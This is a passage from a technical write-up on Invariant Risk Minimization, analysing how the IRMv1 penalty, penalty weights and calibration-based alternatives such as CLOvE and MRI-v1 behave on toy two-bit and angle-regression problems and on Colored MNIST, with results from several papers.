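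These solutions have a simple form. Let A be the output when the bits agree and B the output when they differ, again for X₁ = +1. As before, the derivative in the constraint is a straight-line function of β, so one can use β = 0 and β = 1 in place of the two training environments. At β = 0 the unstable bit is always right, so the bits differ only when the stable bit is wrong. At β = 1 the unstable bit is always wrong, so they agree only when the stable bit is wrong. The two equations are

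$$(1-\alpha)\frac{A}{1+e^{A}}=\alpha\frac{B}{1+e^{-B}},\qquad \alpha\frac{A}{1+e^{-A}}=(1-\alpha)\frac{B}{1+e^{B}}.$$

If A or B is zero, so is the other, which gives the zero predictor. Otherwise one can divide the first equation by the second. Since (1 + e^{−A})/(1 + e^{A}) is just e^{−A}, almost everything cancels, and what remains is

$$e^{A+B}=\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2,\quad\text{so}\quad A+B=2L.$$

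The weight on the stable bit is (A + B)/2, so it is exactly L in every nonzero solution. Now write A = L + t and B = L − t, where t is the weight on the unstable bit. Putting these into either equation gives t = 0, the invariant predictor, or

$$t\coth(t/2)=L\tanh(L/2).$$

For α = 0.05, L is 2.944 and tanh(L/2) is 1 − 2α = 0.9, so the right-hand side is 2.65. The solution is t = ±2.040. The positive solution gives outputs of 4.985 and 0.904, which match the numerical result.

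The ERM predictor has the same form. The two bits' errors are independent, so their log-odds add. The average β is 0.15, so the best weight on the unstable bit for the pooled data is log(0.85/0.15) = 1.735.

| Predictor | Weight on stable bit | Weight on unstable bit | Log loss, β = 0.1 | Log loss, β = 0.2 | Log loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Invariant | 2.944 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
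| Mixed | 2.944 | 2.040 | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.522 |
| ERM | 2.944 | 1.735 | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.442 |

As before, the scalar-constrained objective selects the mixed predictor, which does worse than ERM in the test environment. The mixed predictor has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor when the average β is below about 0.258 (Kamath and colleagues put the limit at 0.25).

Under squared loss, the scalar constraint moved weight from the stable bit to the unstable one. Under logistic loss, it leaves the weight on the stable bit unchanged and determines only the weight on the unstable bit. A weight of 2.040 is optimal for a bit that is wrong 11.5% of the time, so the mixed predictor is the one ERM would find in an environment with β = 0.115. If the average β in training were below 0.115, the scalar constraint would reduce the weight on the unstable bit compared with ERM. With β = 0.05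 and β = 0.1, for example, the weight would fall only from 2.51 to 2.04.

### When the extra solutions exist

The left-hand side of the equation for t is never below 2 and approaches 2 as t shrinks to zero. The extra solutions therefore exist only if L·tanh(L/2) is greater than 2, which means α is below about 0.083. Kamath and colleagues report the effect for α below 0.077, but it also occurs at slightly larger values. For example, at α = 0.08 the formula gives outputs of 3.00 and 1.88, which satisfy both equations.

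The limit for logistic loss is lower than the 0.146 for squared loss because tanh levels off, so large outputs all imply nearly the same mean label. As with squared loss, the averages of f·μ(f) and fY, where μ(f) is the mean label the output implies, must change at the same rate as the unstable bit becomes more reliable. This requires v·μ(v) to have an average slope of 1/(1 − 2α) between the outputs B and A. Under squared loss this function is v², whose slope grows without limit. Under logistic loss it is v·tanh(v/2), whose slope never exceeds 1.20. When α is above 0.083, the required slope exceeds this maximum.

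The main squared-loss example uses α = 0.1, where L·tanh(L/2) is only 1.76. At this α, the scalar constraint has two extra solutions under squared loss and none under logistic loss, although the data and the exact constraint are the same.

That comparison covers only predictors that are linear in the two bits. Predictors that treat the two labels differently can also satisfy the logistic constraint. Let w₀ and w₃ again be the constant term and the weight on X₁X₂, with a = 1 − 2α and b now the training average of 1 − 2β. For solutions close to the invariant predictor, the training risk exceeds that of the invariant predictor by approximately

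$$\tfrac18(1-a^2)\big(w_0^2+w_3^2-2ab\,w_0w_3\big),$$

which is positive unless both weights are zero. Nearby solutions of this kind are therefore never preferred, whereas under squared loss some of them have a lower risk than the invariant predictor. The expansion does not rule out a better solution further away.

### Calibration against one rescaling test

The exact constraint amounts to calibration in every environment, meaning that predicted probabilities must match actual frequencies. Converting the mixed predictor's outputs to probabilities shows how far it is from being calibrated. Both probabilities in the table are for the label that the stable bit indicates.

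| Environment | Bits | Share of inputs | Predicted probability | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | agree | 0.86 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| β = 0.1 | differ | 0.14 | 0.712 | 0.679 |
| β = 0.2 | agree | 0.77 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| β = 0.2 | differ | 0.23 | 0.712 | 0.826 |
| β = 0.9 | agree | 0.14 | 0.993 | 0.679 |
| β = 0.9 | differ | 0.86 | 0.712 | 0.994 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of such gaps. It is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the data. For the mixed predictor, the ECE is 0.5 percentage points in the first training environment, 3.1 in the second and 29 in the test environment. The best temperature is exactly 1 in all three, although the best function of the same outputs would cut the test log loss from 0.522 to 0.119.

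A proper loss, such as log loss, is one that the true probabilities minimize. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor is nearly calibrated if no function from a certain family of smooth adjustments to its predictions lowers a proper loss by much, and that the converse also holds. For log loss, *L_2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) applies the adjustments to the log-odds outputs. Temperature scaling tries only one kind of adjustment, so a predictor whose loss it can't lower is not guaranteed to be nearly calibrated.

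Wald and colleagues turn the wider test into a training penalty called CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments). For each pair of examples from the same environment, CLOvE multiplies the two examples' gaps between correctness and confidence. It weights each product by a kernel, a function that is largest when the two confidences are close, and then averages the results. The penalty is zero only if the classifier is calibrated in every training environment.

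The IRMv1 penalty is also an average over pairs. Squaring the derivative gives

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[f f'\,(\tanh(f/2)-Y)(\tanh(f'/2)-Y')\big],$$

where (f, Y) and (f′, Y′) are two independent examples from the same environment. The weight here is the product of the two outputs, whether or not they are close. An error at an output of 5 can therefore cancel an error at 0.9, which a kernel of the first kind prevents. Wald and colleagues illustrate the difference in the plane of A and B. For each environment, the predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty form whole curves, whereas the calibrated ones are isolated points. The two environments share only two of those points, the zero predictor and the invariant predictor.

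### Experiments with networks

Wald and colleagues tested the logistic failure case on Colored MNIST with the roles of the features reversed. Colour was the stable feature, with an error rate of 0.05, and the digit was unstable, with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in the test environment. They trained 100 networks each with ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE, using random hyperparameters. The IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective at λ = 1,000,000 had a test log loss close to the mixed predictor's 0.52. The CLOvE network with the lowest objective had a test log loss close to the invariant predictor's 0.20. The two-bit calculation therefore gave roughly the right loss for the network that best minimized the IRMv1 objective.

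The result is less clear when the digit is the stable feature. Wald and colleagues point out that, at α = 0.05, networks misread digits about as often as the labels are flipped, which makes the exact invariant classifier hard to find even with CLOvE. Kamath and colleagues likewise found the failure easier to see when colour was stable than when the digit was, and easier to see with squared loss than with logistic loss.

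Calibration in the training environments may also be a better guide than the penalty for choosing among trained networks. Across the networks Wald and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST, average expected calibration error on held-out data from the training environments correlated with test accuracy at −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. They then selected networks by each measure, subject to a minimum validation accuracy. On the original benchmark, with α = 0.25, the two measures led to about equally good networks for most values of that minimum. With α = 0.05, selecting by the penalty led to worse networks. This agrees with the formula, which gives extra solutions only for α = 0.05.

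Later studies measured how well calibrated IRMv1 networks are. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) reports results for ResNet-18 image networks trained on four datasets. Two contain artificially coloured images, and the relation between colour and label changes between environments. The other two, PACS and VLCS, contain ordinary images from different sources or in different styles. All numbers below are percentages on test environments.

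| Dataset | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, IRMv1 | ECE, ERM | ECE, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 28.4 | 74.3 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| PACS | 76.7 | 75.5 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| VLCS | 57.7 | 58.4 | 22.1 | 22.8 |

IRMv1 greatly improves calibration on the coloured datasets but not on the others. On Colored MNIST, its training penalty fell almost to zero in the last 50 epochs, yet two variants with higher penalties had better test calibration and accuracy. These variants square each example's derivative before averaging, so errors of opposite sign no longer cancel. Their advantage was small across the four datasets, with average ECEs of 16.1 and 15.2, against 16.4 for IRMv1.

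*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) measured invariance by the variance of the ECE across environments. It compared ERM, IRMv1 and four variants on rotated digits, PACS and VLCS, which have 5 to 10 classes, and stopped training early to keep test accuracies similar. The average variance was 31.1 for IRMv1 and 13.4 for ERM, so IRMv1 was less invariant than ERM by this measure. Most of the difference came from VLCS, where the variances were 66.0 and 18.0. IB-IRM, a variant that also penalizes the variance of the learned features, averaged 9.4. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, raising λ steadily improved the test calibration of IRMv1.

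Equal ECEs are weak evidence of invariance, though, because the ECE ignores the direction of an error. If a predictor is calibrated on the pooled data of two equally large environments, its errors at each output cancel between them, so its ECE is the same in both. In the logistic two-bit example, the ERM predictor has an ECE of 1.6 points in both training environments, so it would look perfectly invariant if only those two were compared. Yoshida and Naganuma largely avoid this problem by including the test environment, where that predictor's ECE is 24 points.

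A more direct check is to recalibrate networks after training and see whether they improve. Wald and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the top layers of trained networks with CLOvE on WILDS, a collection of realistic datasets with distribution shifts. For networks trained with IRM, accuracy on satellite images of land use rose from 31.3% to 42.2% in the worst region. Their accuracy on tissue images from an unseen hospital rose from 70.9% to 74.0%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation across runs. Networks trained with ERM gained at least as much on both datasets (from 32.6% to 44.2% and from 66.7% to 75.8%), so the improvement is not specific to errors that the IRMv1 penalty misses. Some of it may also come from extra data, since Wald and colleagues fitted the calibration step on validation examples that the original networks had not trained on.

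## Training environments that differ only slightly

No penalty weight λ can exclude the mixed predictor, because its penalty is exactly zero. In practice λ is finite, so a predictor with a small but nonzero penalty can also minimize the IRMv1 objective. When the training environments are similar, the ERM predictor has a small penalty no matter how heavily it relies on the unstable feature.

### The penalty at the ERM predictor

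In the two-bit model with squared loss, the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ has the derivative

$$D(b)=w_1^2+w_2^2-a\,w_1+b\,w_2(2a\,w_1-1)$$

in an environment with parameter b = 1 − 2β. At the ERM predictor the derivative for the pooled data is zero, since otherwise rescaling the outputs would lower the pooled risk. With two equally large training environments, the two derivatives must therefore be equal and opposite. Each has the size

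$$\tfrac12\,|b-b'|\cdot|w_2(2a\,w_1-1)|.$$

The table applies this to the main example and to the probabilities of the original Colored MNIST.

| | Main example | Original Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| α; training values of β | 0.1; 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.25; 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Gap between the two values of b | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ERM weights w₁, w₂ | 0.692, 0.246 | 0.291, 0.598 |
| Size of w₂(2a·w₁ − 1) | 0.026 | 0.424 |
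| Size of each derivative | 0.0013 | 0.042 |
| Each squared derivative | 0.0000017 | 0.0018 |
| Total risk, ERM predictor | 0.311 | 0.436 |
| Total risk, invariant predictor | 0.360 | 0.750 |
| λ at which the two have equal objectives | about 14,000 | about 87 |

In the main example, the ERM predictor scores better on IRMv1 than the invariant predictor until λ reaches about 14,000, and better than the mixed predictor, whose penalty is zero, until λ reaches about 1,900.

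The squared derivative is about a thousand times larger on the original benchmark, and the wider gap accounts for only a factor of four. The remaining factor of 260 comes from w₂(2a·w₁ − 1), which is zero for the mixed predictor. So the penalty in the main example is tiny partly because the environments are similar, but mostly because the ERM predictor is already close to the mixed one.

### Why the penalty falls with the square of the gap

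If the two environments move closer together while the average of b stays the same, the ERM predictor and its advantage in total risk do not change, because both depend only on the pooled data. But the ERM predictor's penalty falls with the square of the gap between the environments. In the main example, moving the training values of β from 0.2 and 0.25 to 0.22 and 0.23 shrinks the gap fivefold, and λ must be about 350,000 for the invariant predictor to match the ERM predictor on the IRMv1 objective.

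The same scaling shows up in the whole objective. For two environments whose values of b differ by g, the sum of the squared derivatives is

$$2\bar D^2+\tfrac12\,g^2\,\big[w_2(2a\,w_1-1)\big]^2,$$

where D̄ is the derivative for the pooled data. The first term tests only whether the outputs have the right overall scale, which ERM already ensures. The second is the only term that responds to instability, and its effective weight is λg². Halving the gap therefore has the same effect on it as dividing λ by four.

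The same argument applies beyond two bits. For any predictor and either loss, the derivative in an environment is the average in that environment of a quantity q that depends on the output and the label. Under squared loss, q is f(X)(f(X) − Y). The averages of q in two environments differ by at most the range of q times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two environments assign to any event. At the ERM predictor, each derivative is half the difference between the two averages in magnitude, if the model can rescale its outputs. The squared derivative therefore shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance.

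A small gap also matters when the scalar constraint selects the right predictor, as it does on the original benchmark. Near the invariant predictor 0.5·X₁, a small weight w₂ on the unstable bit lowers the average risk by about 0.525w₂, while the penalty grows only with the square of w₂. The IRMv1 objective is therefore minimized at w₂ ≈ 4.2/(λg²) for large λ. With the benchmark's gap of 0.2, this is 105/λ, so a λ of 10,500 reduces w₂ to 0.01. With β = 0.14 and 0.16 in training, reducing w₂ to 0.01 would take a λ of about 260,000.

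Wang and colleagues derive the same kind of decay in a simpler model with a fourth-order penalty, where reliance on the shortcut is proportional to 1/(m + λγ). Here m is the curvature of the training loss, λ is the penalty weight, and γ measures how strongly the shortcut's relation to the label varies between environments. If γ is small, the reliance barely falls until λ is very large.

### Raising the weight

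In the main example, increasing λ reduces invariance, although it is the obvious response to similar environments. Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), describes λ as balancing predictive power against invariance, which suggests that a larger value should increase both invariance and training risk.

Kamath and colleagues plotted the IRMv1 solution for this example over a wide range of λ. Because the objective can have several local minima and standard optimizers sometimes stopped at the wrong one, they found all the stationary points whose predictions change sign when the inputs do, and kept the best. The plot confirms that the solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the mixed one as λ increases. Solving the problem at a few values of λ shows where this change happens.

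| λ | Output, bits agree | Output, bits differ | Risk, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.304 |
| 100 | 0.938 | 0.442 | 0.306 |
| 1,000 | 0.946 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| 10,000 | 0.955 | 0.308 | 0.374 |
| infinite (mixed) | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.382 |

At penalty weights λ up to 100, IRMv1 is almost indistinguishable from ERM. At higher weights, its performance on the test environment gets steadily worse. Someone who tried only weights up to 100 would conclude that the penalty has no effect here.

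Even where a larger λ would help, sampling noise limits how far one can raise it. Each derivative is an average over training examples, and its standard error falls only as one over the square root of their number. At the ERM predictor of the main example, it takes about 65,000 examples from the first environment and 75,000 from the second to bring the standard error down to the size of the derivative. Colored MNIST has 50,000 training images across both environments. With the original probabilities, 100 examples per environment are enough to do this.

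Kamath and colleagues considered three training environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where the scalar-constrained objective finds the invariant predictor. They then shifted the probabilities slightly to imitate a finite sample, for instance from (α, β) = (0.25, 0.1) to (0.245, 0.105). For small λ the IRMv1 solutions hardly changed, but as λ grew, the solution for the shifted environments abruptly became the zero predictor. They suggest that λ should grow with the number of examples at a suitable rate, which they do not specify.

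In experiments by Wang and colleagues, increasing the penalty damaged the stable features sooner with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that with too little data per environment, IRMv1 can drive its penalty close to zero without finding an invariant predictor.

A positive guarantee exists, but it assumes the problem away. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, replace the penalty with a limit ε on the average squared derivative and minimize the risk under that limit. For linear models with squared loss, they prove that the solution lies within about √ε of the ideal invariant predictor, given a number of examples that grows as 1/ε². Lowering ε from the original benchmark's 0.0018 to the main example's 0.0000017, so as to exclude the ERM predictor, would multiply that number by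 about a million. (It is a worst-case bound, so the true requirement may be much smaller.)

The proof also needs the environments to be diverse. For a linear predictor with weight vector Φ, the derivative in an environment is the product of Φ with a vector of correlations between the inputs and the prediction error there. Ahuja and colleagues put these vectors in a matrix, one column per environment. They assume that for every predictor further than √ε from the ideal one, the columns are long enough and point in sufficiently different directions that the derivatives cannot all be small. Nearly identical environments violate this assumption because their columns are nearly identical. The main example violates it however much the environments differ, because the mixed predictor is far from the invariant one and its derivatives are all zero.

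### A bound from low training risk

Yoshida and Slavakis analyze similar environments using the training risk. Their theorem assumes that the risk is never negative and that, for a fixed representation, its derivative with respect to the output multiplier changes by at most L for each unit change in the multiplier. If the total training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative is at most 2Lδ in every training environment.

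The proof uses a single gradient step. Moving the multiplier downhill by 1/L times the size of the derivative lowers the risk by at least the squared derivative divided by 2L. If the squared derivative were larger than 2Lδ, this step would lower the risk by more than δ. Since the risk starts at no more than δ, it would become negative, which is impossible.

They conclude that when the environments are very similar and an unstable feature gives a low training risk, the penalty stays small and IRMv1 accepts the feature. The conclusion is right, but the theorem supports it less than they suggest. The theorem bounds the penalty using only the training risk, not the similarity of the environments, and noisy labels keep that risk well above zero. In the main example, L is the average squared output, about 0.7, and δ is 0.311, so the bound on the squared derivative is 0.44. The actual squared derivative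 is about 250,000 times smaller.

A sharper version of the bound explains that value. It replaces δ with the amount by which rescaling the predictor's outputs could lower the risk in that environment, which is what limits the derivative. For half the squared error, the bound then becomes an equality. Each of the two training environments is so close to the pooled data that rescaling the ERM predictor's outputs to suit one of them would lower its risk there by only about one millionth. The original theorem is more informative for networks that fit nearly every training label.

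### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis propose simulating more varied environments without collecting new data. They adapt risk extrapolation, an earlier method that combines the risks of the training environments using weights that sum to one but may be negative. With two environments and weights of 2 and −1, for example, the combination represents a distribution beyond the first environment, in the direction away from the second. This works for any quantity that is an average over the data. The IRMv1 penalty is the square of an average, so they first replace it with the average of each example's squared derivative.

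The mm-IRMv1 method uses the combination that makes the new penalty largest, subject to a lower limit on the weights. v-IRMv1 instead sums the new penalties and adds γ times their variance across environments.

They tested both on a regression with five stable inputs and five unstable inputs. The label is the sum of the stable inputs plus noise, and each unstable input is the label plus noise. A number e, which differs between environments, sets the spread of the stable inputs and the noise in the unstable ones. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned weights on the stable inputs, where the correct weight is 1, and on the unstable inputs, where it is 0.

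| Training values of e | Stable weights, IRMv1 | Stable weights, mm-IRMv1 | Unstable weights, IRMv1 | Unstable weights, mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 | 0.218 | 0.205 | 0.131 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 | 0.222 | 0.464 | 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 | 1.006 | 0.686 | 0.564 |

All errors grew as the environments became more alike, and mm-IRMv1 had the lower error throughout. But with the closest pair, it did no better on the stable inputs than giving them no weight, which would produce an error of exactly 1. Adding environments within a narrow range did not help either. With five environments between 0.1 and 0.5, the IRMv1 error on the stable weights was 1.179, compared with 0.679 for three environments between 0.1 and 1.

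The comparison is somewhat unfair to IRMv1 because Yoshida and Slavakis tried only two values of the penalty weight λ, 1 and 10, for every pair of environments. The λ needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so some of the decline may come from the search range rather than the penalty. The results are also averages over only three runs, and for the most distinct pair the standard deviation of the IRMv1 error (0.840) was larger than the mean error.

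However, the new penalty squares before averaging, so it counts ordinary label noise as a violation. In the two-bit model, the invariant predictor is wrong on 10% of examples, and each error adds to its penalty, which is 0.230 in both environments of the main example. The penalties are 0.113 and 0.130 for the ERM predictor and 0.091 and 0.109 for the mixed predictor. Without extrapolation, the new penalty therefore ranks the three predictors in the wrong order.

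Extrapolation can correct the order, because only the invariant predictor has the same penalty in both environments, but the extrapolation has to be strong. For mm-IRMv1, the lower limit on the weights must be below about −6.5, and for v-IRMv1, γ must exceed about 3,000. The limits tried in the regression went down to −10, which would be enough here. On image data they went only to −1, and γ never exceeded 1.

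The gains on image data were accordingly modest. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy rose from 64.7% for IRMv1 to 66.8% for mm-IRMv1 and 68.1% for v-IRMv1. The average over four datasets was 68.2% for IRMv1, 68.0% for mm-IRMv1 and 69.3% for v-IRMv1.

### How people choose the weight

Published values of λ span nine orders of magnitude. *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (2021) searched from 0.001 to 10. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) used 100 or 1,000, reasoning that the penalty should dominate the training loss. Yoshida and Slavakis used 1,000,000 on their two coloured datasets and 1 on the two with ordinary images. These values are not strictly comparable because the losses and label units differ, but differences in units alone probably don't explain so wide a range.

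Few of these choices rest on a criterion that someone could apply without knowing the answer. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) uses an IRM weight of 100,000 for a toy problem and states that its weights were "roughly optimized by eye". Kamath and colleagues write that there is no known principled way to choose λ. They also point out that Arjovsky and colleagues picked their IRMv1 network using a score that included accuracy on the test environment.

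λ can instead be chosen using validation data from the training environments. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) did this with 20 random configurations and penalty weights between 0.1 and 100,000. However, the unstable feature still works in those environments, so validation accuracy favours the λ that suppresses it least. Selecting by the training objective can also fail. On the original Colored MNIST with squared loss, Kamath and colleagues found that choosing a network this way, at a fixed large λ, gave a notably higher test loss than the zero predictor.

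Most implementations also start with a small penalty weight λ and raise it later, which adds a second setting to choose. Kamath and colleagues, following the original code, held λ at 1 for 50 to 250 steps and then raised it to a random value between 100 and 1,000,000. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) varied the epoch at which λ increased when training on X-ray images. IRM's test accuracy ranged from 56.4% to 59.2%, with standard deviations of 1 to 6 points, so the timing made little measurable difference there.

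*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* provides the most systematic recent evidence. It trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, using three text datasets with inserted shortcuts that were stronger in one training environment than in the other. When the difference in shortcut strength varied and the average stayed fixed, IRMv1 matched ERM at a difference of zero, and its test accuracy tended to rise as the difference widened. Even small differences often produced some improvement, as expected if the solution moves gradually with λg².

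Their standard environments differed widely by the measure used here. In one design, an inserted word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and 20% of the labels were wrong. If the rest of the text revealed the correct label perfectly, the ERM predictor would have a better IRMv1 objective than the invariant one only for λ below about 30. They compared λ values of 50, 75, 100 and 125, all above this threshold, and chose 100 because it was best or nearly best in 31 of 48 comparisons. They judged these values by accuracy on test data with the shortcut reversed, and a practitioner would not have such data.

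The paper describes its results as robust to the choice of λ, and they mostly are, but it also reports exceptions. On news articles with 20% label noise and a shortcut that came from biased selection of examples, raising λ from 100 to 125 cut accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2%. When the shortcut came from a hidden common cause, ERM beat IRMv1 at all four values of λ in each of the twelve settings. In the main experiments, IRMv1 led ERM by 7 to 46 points for the same kind of shortcut, so the advantage must depend on something besides λ.

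Selecting the method by validation accuracy on the training environments would have meant choosing ERM in all nine main configurations. ERM's validation accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points higher than IRMv1's, but IRMv1 did better on the reversed test data in every configuration.

The penalty weight that worked for inserted words was too large for a more meaningful shortcut. In a further experiment, an actor's name added to film reviews hinted at the sentiment. The name agreed with the label every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. At λ = 10, accuracy on the mixed test set was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's 73.9%, and a misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.6 points instead of 18.6. At λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points, but accuracy fell to 70.4% on the mixed test set and to 71.6% on the original reviews without added names, where ERM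 reached 75.9%.

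## A regression on shape and texture, and two alternative conditions

No penalty weight excludes the mixed predictor, so excluding it requires a different condition. Huh and Baidya propose one and compare it with IRMv1 on their own regression problem. An older condition requires the risk to be the same in every environment. Both conditions exclude the mixed predictor, but both fail when labels are noisier in one environment than in another.

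### Angles in place of bits

In Huh and Baidya's regression the label is an angle, uniformly distributed on the circle, and the two inputs are angles too. The shape angle equals the label with probability 0.75 and is otherwise random. The texture angle equals the label with probability 1 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other and 0 in the test environment. (In an image version, each picture superimposes a coarse wave pattern at the shape angle and a fine one at the texture angle.)

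Each angle corresponds to a unit vector. A linear predictor outputs w₁ times the shape vector plus w₂ times the texture vector. The loss is the squared distance between this output and the label vector, and fY now means their dot product. Huh and Baidya don't halve the squared error, so the risks here are on twice the scale of the earlier ones.

A random arrow has an average dot product of zero with any arrow independent of it. So if the texture matches with probability p, the average product is 0.75 for shape and label, p for texture and label, and 0.75p for shape and texture. These are the quantities a, b and ab of the two-bit model. Under squared loss, a linear predictor's risk depends only on these three averages, so the scalar constraint gives the same ellipses as before, with a = 0.75 and training values of 1 and 0.8 for b.

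Since a² is 0.5625, just above 1/2, the ellipses cross at four points. The table lists these points, the ERM predictor, and another predictor discussed below.

| Predictor | w₁ | w₂ | Average training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Invariant | 0.750 | 0 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Mixed | 0.667 | 0.236 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| Mixed, minus sign | 0.667 | −0.236 | 0.712 | 0.500 |
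| ERM | 0.262 | 0.723 | 0.153 | 1.199 |
| Difference-only | 0.667 | 0.450 | 0.242 | 0.647 |

The scalar-constrained objective again selects the mixed predictor. This does much less harm here than in the main two-bit example, because ERM relies mostly on texture and the constraint removes most of that reliance.

### Where gradient descent ends up

Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent on the IRMv1 objective from several starting weights, with a penalty weight of 50,000. The final weights depended on the starting weights, and most runs did not reach the invariant predictor.

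The geometry explains this. The previous section showed that the penalty splits into a large term that penalizes a wrong overall scale of the outputs and a small one that penalizes instability. With a gap of 0.2 between the values of b, their coefficients are 2 and 0.02. A run therefore drops quickly to the ellipse on which the pooled derivative is zero, then drifts slowly along it to a nearby feasible point. If only the penalty acted on the drift, about 40% of the ellipse's length would lead to the mixed predictor, about 40% to the zero predictor, about 13% to the mixed predictor with the minus sign, and 8% to the invariant predictor. The risk term pulls towards larger w₂, which makes the invariant predictor's share slightly smaller.

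The constraint sets the derivative to zero in each environment, which may be too strict, since invariance is a matter of environments agreeing. Huh and Baidya tested a relaxed version that penalizes only the difference between the two derivatives. That difference is proportional to w₂(2a·w₁ − 1), so the feasible set consists of two lines, w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 0.667. The best point on the first line is the invariant predictor, and the best on the second is the difference-only predictor in the table, which has a lower training risk and relies more on texture than the mixed predictor does.

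Every run of the relaxed version ended near the difference-only predictor. Some first approached the line w₂ = 0 and then left it. The two lines cross at w₁ = 0.667, w₂ = 0, where the training risk is 0.444, slightly above the invariant predictor's 0.438. At a penalty weight of 50,000, the risk term is enough to move a run past that increase, so the invariant predictor is not a local minimum.

### The quantity on the other side of the equation

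Huh and Baidya blame the averaging. As in the logistic case, the scalar constraint makes the mean of fY equal the mean of f·μ(f) within each environment, but the mean of f·μ(f) varies between environments. For the mixed predictor in the regression, both means are 0.736 in the first training environment and 0.689 in the second.

They extend the argument to tests that do more than rescale the output. These tests use several functions g₁, g₂ and so on, and require the mean of g(f)·Y to equal the mean of g(f)·μ(f) for each. The right-hand side still varies between environments, and they conclude that no meaningful invariance remains once the family of functions is restricted.

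That conclusion goes too far. In the two-bit model, a predictor that changes sign with its inputs has only two output sizes, A and B, and the scalar constraint lets the errors at A and B cancel. If the mean of f³ times the conditional error must also be zero, the same two error terms must also cancel when weighted by A² and B². When A and B differ, this is possible only if both terms are zero. One extra test function therefore excludes the mixed predictor, although the right-hand side of its equation varies. Predictors with more distinct outputs need more tests.

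### Equal mean of fY

Their replacement compares environments directly. They call the principle MRI, for Mirror Reflected IRM, because it exchanges the roles of output and label: the mean output given the label, rather than the mean label given the output, must be the same in every environment. The practical form, MRI-v1, keeps one average of this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[f(X)\,Y]\quad\text{for every pair of training environments.}$$

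In the regression and the two-bit model, the mean of fY is a·w₁ + b·w₂, so it is the same for two different values of b only if w₂ = 0. This constraint is linear in the weights, so the feasible set is a straight line. The risk has a single minimum on that line, at the invariant predictor. Gradient descent reached the invariant predictor from every starting point Huh and Baidya tried.

Their theorem extends this to many features. The inputs may be any one-to-one linear mixture of stable features and d unstable ones, and the predictor is linear. Each environment has a vector of d averages, each the mean of one unstable feature times the label. If the mean of fY is the same in every training environment, the weights on the unstable features are orthogonal to every difference between two of these vectors. With more than d training environments whose vectors lie in general position, the differences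 span all d dimensions, so every unstable weight is zero.

The proof also requires the stable part of the average to be constant across environments, because otherwise the constraint penalizes stable features too. Huh and Baidya therefore assume that the distributions of the labels and of the stable features are the same in every environment, which exact IRM does not require.

The theorem also depends on its restriction to linear predictors. In the regression, a flexible network could detect whether the shape and texture angles coincide, which happens only when both equal the label. Suppose it outputs 0.70 times the common arrow when they coincide, and 0.86 times the shape arrow plus 0.48 times the texture arrow when they differ. The mean of fY is then 0.644 for every p. The average training risk is 0.356, below the invariant predictor's 0.438, and the test risk is 0.683. Over unrestricted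 functions, MRI-v1 would therefore favor a predictor that uses texture over the invariant one.

The scalar constraint has a similar weakness. The same kind of predictor can satisfy it with a training risk of 0.19 and a test risk of 0.77. Both risks are further from the invariant predictor's than the mixed predictor's are.

### Risks and accuracies in trained networks

Huh and Baidya trained small networks on the image version of the regression, a classification version of it, and two versions of Colored MNIST. They enforced each condition in two ways: with a squared penalty alone, weighted at 10,000, and with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a second term that multiplies each violation by a running total of past violations. The pressure to reduce a violation then grows as long as it persists, so the weight on the squared penalty can stay at around 10.

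The table gives means over ten runs. The oracle is a network trained by ERM on data in which the unstable feature is unrelated to the label. Risks on Colored MNIST are log losses.

| Method | Regression, training risk | Regression, test risk | Original Colored MNIST, test risk | Original, test accuracy | Second version, test risk | Second version, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 74% | 0.24 | 94% |
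| ERM | 0.16 | 1.37 | 1.44 | 10% | 0.73 | 80% |
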